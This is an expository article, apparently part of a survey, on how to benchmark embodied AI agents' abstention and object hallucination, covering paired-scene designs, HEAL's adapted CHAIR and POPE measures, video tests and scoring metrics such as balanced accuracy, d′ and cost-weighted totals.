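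If an evaluator finds a leak, it is better to change the scenes than to delete the questions that the blind model gets right. Brown and colleagues tried deletion on VSI-Bench, using hand-written filters that removed 54% of the questions. The blind score of a fine-tuned video model fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with vision fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. Deleting the same number of questions at random did not widen the gap between the two scores. But the filters removed 85.7% of one question type and 2.3% of another, so the remaining set tests a different mix of skills. On an abstention set, deletion would most affect preference questions and contradictory instructions, which are predictable from their wording for good reason.

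### The same request in two scenes

If the same question appears with two scenes, one where the agent should answer and one where it should abstain, the wording can't reveal the label. Suppose an agent that sees only the text abstains on a question with probability *a*. It is right with probability *a* in the scene that calls for abstention and 1 − *a* in the other. Its average accuracy over the pair is therefore (*a* + 1 − *a*)/2, which is 50% for any value of *a*, no matter how much the agent trains on text.

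In *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?*, Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues (2025) built an EQA benchmark on this principle. Their PQB-EQA (for "per-question balanced") has 424 combinations of question, environment and answer, set in Minecraft. They collected questions from people playing cooperative games, then matched each question with two environments that give it different answers. For example, the answer to "Could you tell me if there are cobwebs on the houses to the southwest?" is yes in one environment and no in the other. Reviewers played through the environments to confirm the answers.

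Balancing a dataset as a whole is weaker than balancing the answers to each question. Shelton and colleagues imagine a set of environments that always contain dogs and never cats. Half the questions ask about dogs and half about cats, so "yes" and "no" are equally common, yet a model can get every question right from the question text alone. AbstainEQA is also balanced only as a whole, since it has equal numbers of abstention and answerable cases but the two groups use different questions.

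On PQB-EQA, GPT-4o answered 50.7% of the questions correctly without images, which is no better than chance. With screenshots from a human player's route, it answered 82.7% correctly. Shelton and colleagues compare this 32-point gap with gaps of 1.8 points on the original EQA benchmark and 6.3 points on the active setting of OpenEQA. The models and scoring methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but the contrast is large. The human players also needed an average of about 279 recorded actions to find an answer, so the questions require exploration, although GPT-4o was given the screenshots and didn't have to explore.

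PQB-EQA doesn't measure abstention. Every question has an answer in both environments, and the format is multiple choice. To adapt the design, an evaluator would choose the second scene so that the request fails there. Wu and colleagues themselves propose building sets with identical questions across varied scenes. Most categories allow it:

| Request | Scene that calls for abstention | Scene that allows a response |
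|---|---|---|
| "What does the painting on the wall depict?" | Three paintings | One painting |
| "What brand is the monitor?" | No legible logo | A visible logo |
| "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?" | No teddy bear | A teddy bear on the bed |
| "What is inside the box?" | Closed box | Open box |
| "Turn off the monitor" | Monitor off | Monitor on |

Changing the scene can't make a request answerable if it contradicts itself, requires a sense the agent lacks, or depends on someone's taste. For these requests, the evaluator has to change something else, and as little of it as possible. The evaluator could pair "Give me the red block without touching it" with "Give me the red block without touching the green one", which has nearly the same words but is feasible. "Hand me my favorite drink" becomes answerable if an earlier message names the drink. These pairs don't guarantee a blind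 score of 50%, so the evaluator should report them separately.

*Semantic Flip* (2026) describes an automatic way to make unanswerable training examples, either by changing the question and keeping the video or by changing the video and keeping the question. Changing only the question would leave clues in the wording. When the video is changed, the new scene should resemble the original. An agent asked about a stove while shown a bathroom only needs to notice that it is in the wrong room, so a kitchen without a stove is a fairer test.

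Scenes can also reveal the label. If the rooms in the abstention cases are darker or more cluttered, an agent could learn to decline whenever a room is dark. A text-only baseline can't detect this, but crossing two questions with two scenes prevents it. For example, one room might have a single painting and two lamps, and another three paintings and a single lamp. "What does the painting depict?" is answerable only in the first room, and "What colour is the lamp?" only in the second. Each question and each room appears once with each label, so an agent has to combine the two to do better than chance.

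### Splitting by template and category

Paired scenes protect the test, but an evaluator who trains a model or tunes a prompt also has to keep the training material separate. A random split won't do this, because if 80% of AbstainEQA's 16,360 pairs went into training at random, a test question would have a 99.8% chance of having at least one of its four other paraphrases in the training set. All paraphrases of a question must go on the same side of the split, and so must both scenes of a swapped pair.

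Questions about the same scene should also be kept in one group, because they share facts. When Brown and colleagues did this, the score of a simple statistical model on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, so part of its original score had come from training on other questions about the same scene.

For generated instructions, the evaluator should hold out whole templates. RoboAbstention draws its 957 already-satisfied instructions from just six templates, about 160 each. A random split would put all six in both the training and test sets, and a model could learn the six patterns instead of checking whether, for example, a drawer is already shut. Holding out two of the six would be better, but the test would then have only two phrasings. The category needs more templates, or people to reword some of the instructions.

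Holding out a whole category is a harder test. An evaluator might train a model on missing and ambiguous objects, then test it on instructions that are already satisfied, such as turning off a monitor that is already off, with matching answerable cases for each. A model that has learned to compare a request with the scene has some chance of recognizing these cases, while one that has learned which words go with abstention has almost none. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may check for objects reliably and still never have learned that a request can be pointless. The held-out category should therefore depend on the scene in a similar way to the training categories. Holding out questions of taste would mostly test whether the model shares the annotators' view of what counts as a matter of taste.

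## Testing for hallucinated objects and plans

Abstention labels don't reveal invented objects, so they need a separate test. The evaluator sets up a situation likely to make the agent invent something, then compares its output with a list of what the scene contains. The two usual ways of counting invented objects come from research on image description, and a robot's plan differs from a caption in ways that affect what these counts measure.

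### CHAIR and POPE

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) to measure errors such as a caption that describes a woman sitting on a bench when the photograph has no bench. One version of CHAIR divides the number of hallucinated objects by the total number of objects the caption mentions. A second version gives the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, which ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% for the models tested on a standard set of images.

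CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that LLaVA, an open VLM, scored 10.5% when prompted for a "short caption" and 18.8% when prompted for a "brief description". They proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), in which the evaluator asks the model yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object in the image. The other half name absent objects, which the evaluator picks at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. The last method produces the hardest questions. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, answered 88.7% of questions correctly when the absent objects were picked at random and 74.4% with the last method.

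Another of the five, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to almost every question. Its precision was 50% and its recall 100%, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 66.7%. That score is misleading without the share of "yes" answers, which Li and colleagues report beside it.

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, adapted both measures to plans. They kept the CHAIR formula but changed POPE in two ways. They probe only for absent objects, and they put the question to the finished output ("Is a washing machine mentioned?") instead of asking the model about the scene:

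- CHAIR = hallucinated items mentioned / all items mentioned
- POPE = probes about absent objects that get a "yes" / all probes about absent objects

Suppose a kitchen contains a cup, a plate, a table and a sink. The user says, "Put the cup and plate in the dishwasher with a detergent tablet and turn it on." The planner returns three steps: put the cup in the dishwasher, put the plate in the dishwasher, turn on the dishwasher. The plan mentions three different objects and one of them, the dishwasher, isn't in the kitchen, so CHAIR is 1/3, or 33%. The evaluator probes for two absent objects, the dishwasher and the tablet. The plan mentions one of these, the dishwasher, so POPE is 1/2, or 50%.

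If the planner adds two pointless steps that involve the table and the sink, CHAIR falls to 1/5, or 20%, while POPE stays at 50%. If the planner returns no steps, POPE is 0% and CHAIR is 0/0, so the evaluator needs a rule for scoring empty plans.

Neither measure accounts for omissions from the output. For captions, *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) reports F1 alongside CHAIR to distinguish models that hallucinate less from those that merely describe less. Plans need a similar check, because a planner that plans only half the task has fewer chances to invent an object.

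### Four mismatches between task and scene

Ordinary prompts rarely provoke hallucinated objects in plans, so Chakraborty and colleagues altered the prompts in an existing planning benchmark. The model receives a task description and a text list of the objects in the scene and their possible states. It returns a set of goals in a formal notation, such as "washing machine: on" or "soap inside washing machine". Other software turns the goals into actions, so an invented object in the goals affects every later step.

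The tasks come from two household simulators. VirtualHome describes activities loosely ("write an email"), so the model has to work out which objects to use, while BEHAVIOR's descriptions are explicit (put the modem under the table). HEAL has 2,574 altered prompts of four kinds.

| Alteration | Example | Right response | Prompts in VirtualHome | Prompts in BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor added to the task | Shelve the books without bumping into the printer; there is no printer | The original plan | 338 | 100 |
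| Needed object removed from the scene | Pack the books in the carton; there are no books | No plan | 582 | 678 |
| Synonyms substituted in the scene | The task says "bucket" and the scene list says "pail" | The original plan, with the scene's names | 338 | 100 |
| All needed objects absent | Put the book on the shelf; the scene has a scanner, a table and a floor | No plan | 338 | 100 |

About a third of the prompts still call for a plan, so the set could support a proper abstention score, but Chakraborty and colleagues don't report how often models wrongly return an empty plan on those prompts.

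They tested 12 language models from 2024 and early 2025, one of them with its reasoning mode both on and off. The table gives object CHAIR scores in VirtualHome for some of these models, and POPE scores for the last condition.

| Model | Unaltered | Distractor | Object removed | Synonyms | All absent | All absent, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% | 66.5% |
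| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 18.4% | 47.1% |

GPT-4o almost never hallucinates on the unaltered prompts and mostly ignores distractors. But when the room contains none of the objects it needs, it does about as badly as Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model. A test with only feasible tasks would not have revealed this weakness.

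Thinking doubled the CHAIR of Gemini 2.5 Flash when all the needed objects were absent, though it halved the rate with synonyms. The reasoning text of two smaller models, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, suggests how this might happen. Given a laundry task and a scene with only a table, a cupboard and a plate, one of them writes that the washing machine isn't on the list but is implied by the task, and adds it. The inference has some basis, since someone who asks for a wash probably owns a washing machine and the list could be incomplete. But the resulting goals include the machine without marking it as an assumption. We can only guess whether Gemini goes wrong in the same way.

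CHAIR and POPE can also disagree about which simulator causes more trouble, so relying on only one of them can mislead. When all needed objects are absent, Google's Gemma-2-9B has a higher CHAIR in BEHAVIOR than in VirtualHome (73.1% against 52.6%) but a much lower POPE (19.7% against 66.8%). One possible explanation is that it returned many empty plans in BEHAVIOR. These would lower POPE, but they would leave CHAIR unchanged if the evaluator pools the objects from all plans, because an empty plan contains no objects.

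### Pictures, lists and second chances

HEAL mainly tests whether a model sticks to a correct description of the room. The scene list comes from the simulator and contains no mistakes, so none of those results measure visual perception. A real robot has to build its list from camera images and will miss or misname some objects.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran a small comparison with three VLMs, limited to distractors in VirtualHome because adding a distractor doesn't change the simulated room. Gemma-3-12B had a POPE of 36.7% with images alone, 33.0% with the text list alone and 24.1% with both. The order was the same for the other two models, although for Qwen2.5-VL-7B images and text differed by only 1.5 points (31.8% and 30.3%, against 24.4% with both). The paper attributes the improvement from combining them to the model checking one source against the other. That is plausible, but the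 experiment didn't test it, and a second description might help simply by repeating what is in the room.

They also had three of the language models revise their responses after two kinds of feedback. Knowledge-Augmented Feedback tells the model only that its response is inconsistent with the scene and asks for a revision. Self-Correcting Woodpecker lists the hallucinated objects by name. Naming the objects nearly eliminated distractors from the responses. Llama-3-8B's POPE fell from 60.5% to 46.0% with the general message and to zero with the specific one. The models were much less ready to drop the whole task when all the objects it needed were absent. In that case, Llama-3-8B's POPE fell from 66.5% to 59.1% with the general message and 25.4% with the specific one, and Qwen-14B's fell from 70.7% to 55.4% and 42.4%.

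The specific message requires a checker that already has information on which objects are missing. A robot with such a checker could decline the task without querying the model again.

*3D-VCD* (Ogunleye, Abdelrahman and Lourentzou, 2026) describes a way to correct hallucinations by running the model on both the true scene and a corrupted copy with wrong object labels or positions. The method makes the model less likely to produce words that are equally probable for both scenes. On 3D-POPE, a version of POPE for three-dimensional scenes, this raised accuracy by 8.1% to 35.8% relative to the uncorrected model and cut the share of "yes" answers by 10.9% to 24.7%. Part of the accuracy gain may come from the model answering "yes" less often in general, which would help any model that gives that answer too often.

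### What the rates count

The synonym condition mostly measures which name the model uses for an object. If the scene list has "pail" and the model writes "bucket", HEAL counts a hallucination even though the object is in the scene. In the original CHAIR, by contrast, Rohrbach and colleagues mapped synonyms to a common category before counting, so "player" counts as a person.

The mismatch can still matter in practice, since software that looks up "bucket" in a list containing only "pail" will find nothing, but this is an interface error that a dictionary of synonyms can fix. Some of the substitutions may also be poor, since GPT-4o generated them from a prompt whose worked example turns "dining room" into "mess hall". Including the synonym condition in an average of the four conditions would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet look considerably worse at keeping to objects in the scene than it is, because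 its CHAIR is 31.0% with synonyms and 14.4% with all the needed objects absent.

Distractors raise a similar problem. In the printer example, the model's goal was for the robot not to touch the printer. This goal counts as a hallucination because the printer doesn't exist, but avoiding an imaginary printer does no harm, while searching for one wastes time.

A refusal can also name the missing object. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered one impossible request by explaining that the phone was not in the list of objects. If the evaluator searches the whole reply for "phone", it will count this correct abstention as a hallucination. The search should cover only the goals or steps the robot would carry out.

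HEAL reports a second CHAIR score, for states, which has the opposite weakness. It flags states outside the permitted vocabulary, such as "arranged" as the goal for a chair, but misses wrong states that are in the vocabulary. For example, it would not flag a plan to make the clean plates dirty.

### Tests with video

*ECBench* (Dang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also tests perception, with 4,324 questions about videos of indoor scenes. Of these, 534 concern hallucination and fall into seven types. Four types involve scenes that defy common sense in their layout, an object's properties, how objects compare or which objects occur together. The other three involve questions with a missing, erroneous or ambiguous reference.

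The team filmed some unusual scenes themselves, such as a toothbrush next to a stove. In another example, a kitchen contains ping-pong paddles, but GPT-4o answers that it doesn't. HEAL's version of POPE can't detect this error because it probes only for absent objects. Measuring false denials as well as invented objects also requires probes for unexpected objects that are present.

GPT-4o scored 45.7 out of 100 on the common-sense questions with 8 frames from each video and 57.0 with 32 frames. On the questions with faulty references, it scored 9.5 with 8 frames and 7.7 with 32. People scored 96.9 on the common-sense questions and 82.7 on those with faulty references. The extra frames helped the model accept what was in the room but did not make it less likely to go along with the user's faulty references. It scored zero on the ambiguous references. The faulty-reference questions overlap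 with the false presuppositions and underspecified references in AbstainEQA, so ECBench's "hallucination" score on them is close to an abstention score.

Without the video, GPT-4o scored only 5.4 on the common-sense questions. This low score doesn't show that the questions require the video. The scenes were chosen to make the sensible guess wrong, so a text-only model that learned to give the less likely answer might do well. Pairing each odd scene with a normal one would prevent this.

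A larger video test gave similar results for models from that period. In *EGOILLUSION*, Seth, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) wrote 8,000 questions about 1,400 first-person videos to trigger hallucinations about sights and sounds. GPT-4o and Gemini reached only 59% accuracy.

### Robots that name no objects

A VLA that outputs only motor commands mentions no objects, so neither CHAIR nor POPE applies, and researchers look at its movements instead. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removes a bottle of salad dressing from a scene and asks the robot to put it in a basket. The robot reaches for the spot where the bottle usually stands and closes its gripper on air. It also makes nearly the same movements when the bottle is there and the instruction is a string of random letters. A memorised movement explains both results, so they are not good evidence that the model "sees" a bottle.

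*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the term *state hallucination* for a robot that keeps acting as if an earlier step had worked. The gripper closes on nothing, moves to the destination and opens there. The analysis compares three groups: successes without state hallucination, failures with it and failures without it. A missed grasp alone may only be clumsiness, so moving an empty gripper to the destination is stronger evidence that the robot isn't checking its progress. The three groups leave out cases where the robot misses, tries again and succeeds, which is the desired behavior.

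Other definitions depart further from the original idea. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) counts any physically infeasible action as a hallucination, whether or not the objects exist. *RynnUnify* (2026) includes a 200-task benchmark for models that plan by generating a video of the task, with an audit for objects that appear or vanish without cause. Rates under these definitions aren't comparable with one another or with CHAIR scores.

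### Real objects, wrong plan

In one VirtualHome prompt, the task is to turn on the washing machine, but the scene has none. The model plans to turn on the shower instead. Every object in the plan exists, so CHAIR and POPE are both zero. In another prompt, the user wants the robot to pick up and stroke a cat. The model states that there is no cat, then sets a goal of picking up a pair of trousers. These are substitutions of the kind that Yeke and colleagues found in RoboAbstention, and none of them raises the hallucination rate.

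To check how common this is, Chakraborty and colleagues took the outputs with no hallucination from five of the larger models in VirtualHome and counted how many were refusals or empty plans. Ideally all of them would be, since both conditions in the table call for no plan.

| Model | Object removed | All needed objects absent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | 66.4% |
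| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.1% | 19.0% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 17.3% |

When all the needed objects are absent, Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest CHAIR of the 12 models, at 6.0%. But about a quarter of its hallucination-free outputs were plans for a task it couldn't do, as were more than four fifths of Mistral Large's. These two fractions exclude outputs with invented objects, most of which are presumably also missed abstentions, so abstention recall over all the prompts is probably lower than the fractions suggest.

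The figures for a single removed object are harder to interpret because some of the apparent failures may be reasonable partial plans. If only the soap is missing, a robot could sensibly load the clothes and report that it has no soap, but HEAL's labels require it to produce no plan. When everything the task needs is absent, no partial plan would be reasonable.

These five models also had trouble with feasible tasks. Among hallucination-free outputs on unaltered prompts, their goals matched the reference goals with an F1 between 26% and 43%. The reference may leave out some acceptable alternatives, but naming only real objects evidently isn't enough for a planner to produce the right goals.

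A low hallucination rate can also come from declining too much. *VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shortened 1,303 household instructions without changing the task, for instance from "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread". Human annotators confirmed that each short version was still clear and feasible in its scene. Across six agents, the rate of empty plans rose by 54.1% relative to the full instructions, and the success rate fell by 19.7%. An empty plan contains no invented objects, so these agents would have appeared to improve when measured by HEAL's POPE.

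A hallucination rate can't replace an abstention score, because it is near zero for a planner that declines only when it should, for one that declines everything, and for one that uses real objects to do something the user didn't ask for, such as turning on the shower. To tell these planners apart, an evaluator has to record for every prompt whether the agent declined, whether the objects it named exist, and whether its plan does what the user asked.

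## Choosing the score

A useful score should rank an agent that can tell answerable cases from those where it should abstain above agents that always answer or always abstain without looking at the scene, but some common scores do not.

### Three agents on one test

Suppose an evaluator runs three agents on 100 answerable cases and 100 abstention cases. One agent always answers and another always abstains. A selective agent abstains on 60 of the abstention cases and 10 of the answerable ones. The usual scores all come from counts like these:

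- *Abstention recall* = abstention cases on which the agent abstains / all abstention cases
- *False abstention rate* = answerable cases on which the agent abstains / all answerable cases
- *Abstention precision* = abstentions that fall on abstention cases / all abstentions
- *F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- *Balanced accuracy* = (recall + 1 − false abstention rate) / 2

| Score | Always answers | Always abstains | Selective |
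|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| False abstention rate | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Abstention precision | Undefined (no abstentions) | 50% | 85.7% |
| F1 | 0% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy puts the selective agent 25 points ahead of both others. F1 puts it only four points ahead of the agent that always abstains. The reason is easier to see with F1 written in counts:

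F1 = 2 × correct abstentions / (2 × correct abstentions + false abstentions + missed abstentions)

F1 is 120/(120 + 10 + 40) for the selective agent and 200/(200 + 100 + 0) for the agent that always abstains. The formula has no term for answerable cases that the agent answers. The selective agent has 90 of these and the other has none, but F1 reflects the difference only through the number of false abstentions.

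The problem also occurs with real agents. When Wu and colleagues gave an exploring agent a prompt listing the five reasons to abstain, the agent reached an F1 of 66.42%, the highest of the three prompts they tried on it. Its other scores imply that it abstained on all 184 answerable questions and on 183 of the 184 it should have declined.

Wu and colleagues don't report false abstention rates, but a reader can calculate them. On a test with equal numbers of cases where the agent should answer and cases where it should decline, the false abstention rate is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. For the selective agent, this is 0.6 × 0.143 / 0.857, or 10%.

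### When the mix of cases changes

Recall and the false abstention rate each use only one kind of case, so they stay the same, apart from chance, if the evaluator adds more of the other kind. Precision and F1 change. If a share *s* of requests calls for abstention, then

precision = *s* × recall / (*s* × recall + (1 − *s*) × false abstention rate)

With the 32.4% share of unanswerable questions that Wu and colleagues found in their survey, the same selective agent's precision falls from 85.7% to about 74%. This is because answerable questions are more common, and each carries the same 10% risk of a false abstention. About one in four of the agent's abstentions would be a mistake, compared with one in seven on the balanced test.

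F1 reverses the ranking once abstention cases make up more than about 56% of a test, scoring the agent that always abstains above the selective one. On a test with only abstention cases, such as RoboAbstention, always abstaining earns a perfect F1. Precision is still worth reporting because it shows how much a user can trust an "I can't tell", but the evaluator should calculate it for the share of abstention cases expected in use.

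When abstention cases are rare, plain accuracy, the share of all decisions to answer or abstain that are right, favors an agent that always answers. If 32.4% of cases call for abstention, that agent scores 67.6%. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving half the weight to cases that call for an answer and half to cases that call for abstention, however many there are of each.

### Whether the answers are right

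All of these scores would be the same whether the selective agent answered its 90 answerable questions correctly or incorrectly, so the evaluator needs a separate score for *answer correctness*. Wu and colleagues use the method from OpenEQA, in which a language model compares each response with a reference answer and gives it a mark *m* from 1 to 5. They convert each mark to (*m* − 1)/4 and take the average as a percentage. In one example from the marking prompt, the question is who is standing at the table, the reference answer is "woman", and the response "Jessica" gets a 3, which is worth 50%.

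An evaluator must also decide how to score false abstentions. Suppose the selective agent attempts 90 of 100 answerable questions and gets 72 right. It is correct on 80% of the answerable questions it attempts but only 72% of all answerable questions. The first figure measures how reliable its answers to answerable questions are, while the second also counts the ones it declines. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) recommends tracking both, since a model can raise the first by declining anything difficult.

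*Hallucination and Abstention in Embodied Question Answering: Measuring When an Agent Should Decline* mentions F1 as one way to combine the two scores. This F1 is the harmonic mean of 72% and 80% (75.8%), not of abstention precision and recall. A paper that reports "F1" without defining it could mean either.

In AbstainEQA, the agent that declined all 184 answerable questions has a correctness score of 23.60%, presumably because the average includes some credit for abstentions. The share of all answerable questions that an agent answers correctly is easier to interpret when comparing agents, because an agent that always abstains gets zero.

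### Discrimination and readiness to abstain

A prompt that encourages an agent to abstain will usually raise its recall and its false abstention rate together. To find out whether the agent has also become better at telling the cases apart, an evaluator can borrow *d′* ("d-prime") from signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals:

*d′* = *z*(recall) − *z*(false abstention rate)

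The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 because half the curve lies below its middle. Similarly, *z*(60%) is 0.25 and *z*(10%) is −1.28, so the selective agent has a *d′* of 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. An agent that abstains equally often on both kinds of cases has a *d′* of zero.

The idea behind the formula is that each case produces some amount of internal evidence in favour of abstaining, and the agent abstains when the evidence passes a cutoff. The evidence varies from case to case but tends to be higher for abstention cases, and *d′* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The cutoff is the agent's *criterion*. One standard measure of it is

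*c* = −[*z*(recall) + *z*(false abstention rate)] / 2

A positive *c* means that the agent is reluctant to abstain, and the selective agent's *c* is 0.51. Suppose a new prompt lowers the cutoff until the agent's recall reaches 80%. If *d′* remains 1.53, the false abstention rate rises to about 24% and *c* falls to −0.07. F1 rises from 70.6% to 78.3% and balanced accuracy from 75% to 77.8%. A developer could report the eight-point gain in F1 as an improvement in the agent's awareness of its limits, although the agent is no better at distinguishing the cases.

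The formula assumes that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for abstention cases and answerable cases. This *equal-variance* assumption is doubtful for a test that mixes five categories of abstention case, because some will be obvious to the agent and others nearly undetectable. Suppose the evidence from abstention cases has 1.5 times the spread of the evidence from answerable cases. Lowering the selective agent's cutoff until its false abstention rate is 31% would then reduce its calculated *d′* from 1.53 to 1.27, even though only the cutoff has changed.

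An evaluator can check the equal-variance assumption by running the agent with several prompts or confidence cutoffs and plotting *z*(recall) against *z*(false abstention rate). If the assumption holds, the points should fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. If the slope clearly differs from 1, the whole set of points is more informative than any single *d′*. Calculating *d′* separately for each category should also help.

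The formula also fails for abstention rates of 0% and 100%, where *z* is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of abstentions and 1 to the number of cases before calculating each rate. Both agents that ignore the scene then correctly get a *d′* of zero.

### Putting a cost on wrong answers

The criterion also matters to users, because a robot with a high *d′* will still answer when it should abstain if its criterion is too lenient. How readily an agent should abstain depends on how much harm wrong answers do. A simple score that reflects this gives 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

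The selective agent gives 72 right answers and 58 wrong ones. The wrong answers are 18 on answerable cases and all 40 of its answers on abstention cases, for which it had no grounds. Its total is 72 − 58λ. Suppose the agent that always answers gets 77 of the 100 answerable questions right. Its total is then 77 − 123λ.

| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | Always answers | Always abstains | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
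| 0 | 77 | 0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 0 | 43 |
| 1 | −46 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | −292 | 0 | −102 |

With no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), the agent that never abstains scores highest. The selective agent overtakes it once λ exceeds about 0.08. But only 55% of the selective agent's answers are right, so always abstaining scores higher once λ exceeds about 1.24 (72/58). To be more useful than a robot that never answers at such penalties, the agent would need better discrimination or would have to abstain more readily.

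The total also depends on the mix of cases. If only 32.4% of requests call for abstention, the selective agent gives fewer unwarranted answers and is worth using until λ reaches about 1.94.

Giving zero for every abstention is a simplification. A false abstention deprives the user of a useful answer, and the total accounts for this because the agent misses a chance to earn a point. But the total doesn't account for the annoyance a robot causes when it blocks a doorway while waiting for clarification. An evaluator could subtract a second, smaller penalty for each false abstention.

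### Who should set the cost

The right λ depends on what happens after a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare making up the meaning of an acronym with making up the capacity limit of an elevator, which could get someone hurt. Even for one question, some errors are worse than others. Overestimating the elevator's capacity is worse than underestimating it. Similarly, an agent that calls a wet bathroom floor dry may cause a fall, whereas calling a dry floor wet makes someone walk carefully for no reason.

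A single λ can therefore hide the errors that matter most. Suppose five of the selective agent's 58 wrong answers concern hazards such as wet floors and lose 10 points each, while the other 53 lose half a point each. The agent's total is 72 − 50 − 26.5, or −4.5. If every error lost half a point, the total would be 43.

The people responsible for the robot's use, such as a care home's managers, are best placed to set these penalties, in consultation with the residents who would suffer from its mistakes. The agent's developer shouldn't set them after seeing the results, since nearly any agent looks good at some value of λ. Benchmark designers don't know where others will use the agent. Kalai and colleagues considered a penalty that matches real harm and judged it impractical for a general test, because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users.

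They propose announcing the penalty in the prompt instead, even if the value is somewhat arbitrary. The agent can then work out how sure it has to be before answering (more than λ/(1 + λ) for a penalty of λ, or 75% for a penalty of 3). Their 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% level, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper. A benchmark can run the same questions at several announced penalties and publish all the totals, so a care home can use the result for the penalty closest to its own situation.

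Announcing the penalty for wrong answers also makes the comparison between agents fairer. If the instructions don't mention it, an agent that guesses freely and one that guesses rarely may differ only in what their developers assumed about the scoring.

### Risk–coverage curves and effective reliability

If an agent attaches a confidence score to each answer, an evaluator can examine every possible cutoff for declining at once. *Coverage* is the share of questions the agent answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose an agent's five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. If it gives only the first two, coverage is 40% and risk is zero. Risk is 33% at 60% coverage, 25% at 80% and 40% at 100%. Plotting these pairs gives a *risk–coverage curve*. A better agent has a lower curve because it makes fewer errors for the same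 number of answers.

Research on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about single images, combines the two quantities into a score called *effective reliability*. It is the cost-weighted total divided by the number of questions. An answer that matches only some of the human reference answers earns partial credit, and the penalty applies only to answers that earn none. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is

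effective reliability = coverage × (1 − risk) − λ × coverage × risk

The selective agent answers 130 of the 200 questions (65% coverage) and gets 58 of those wrong (44.6% risk). With λ = 1, its effective reliability is 0.07, or 14 points divided by 200 questions.

A common exaggeration is to report that a new method has raised accuracy to 95% when it may only have made the model answer fewer questions. The curve prevents this because answering fewer questions moves the model along the same curve. Yona and colleagues recommend fixing an error rate and showing that the new method keeps more of the correct answers at that rate.

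Their simulation shows that a model may have to withhold many right answers to reduce its error rate. The simulated model is wrong 25% of the time when it answers everything, and its confidence scores are well *calibrated*, meaning that answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Yet it must withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%, because many right and wrong answers have similar confidence scores. Calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by their confidence scores. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help it choose which answers to withhold.

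Many embodied agents return a sentence or a plan without a confidence score, so one run gives only one point on a curve. An evaluator can still get a rough curve by telling the agent a different penalty in each run, but only if the agent changes its behavior in response.

### Scoring pairs

When each request appears in two scenes, one that supports an answer and one that doesn't, the evaluator can score the two together. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) test a method for making VLMs abstain on MM-UPD, an image benchmark that pairs solvable and unsolvable versions of its questions. *Dual accuracy* is the share of such pairs in which the model answers the solvable version correctly and declines the unsolvable one.

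An agent earns a dual accuracy of zero if it always answers, always abstains, or sees only text and responds the same way whenever it receives the same question. If it abstains at random with probability *a*, its chance of making the right decision in both scenes is *a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 25%, and it still has to guess the answer. All of these agents would score 50% on balanced accuracy on the same pairs, which a casual reader might take to mean that they are half competent.

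Dual accuracy depends on which cases the agent gets right as well as how many. If the 200 cases formed 100 pairs, the selective agent's 72 right answers and 60 correct abstentions would give a dual accuracy of anywhere from 32% to 60%, depending on how often the two fell in the same pair. A low figure would suggest that the agent gets some cases right by responding according to question type, for instance by declining every question about brands and answering every question about colours.

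However, dual accuracy doesn't show why a pair failed. The agent may have misread a logo, declined when the logo was visible, or invented a brand when it wasn't, and these errors have very different consequences. An evaluation should therefore report recall, the false abstention rate and correctness alongside dual accuracy.

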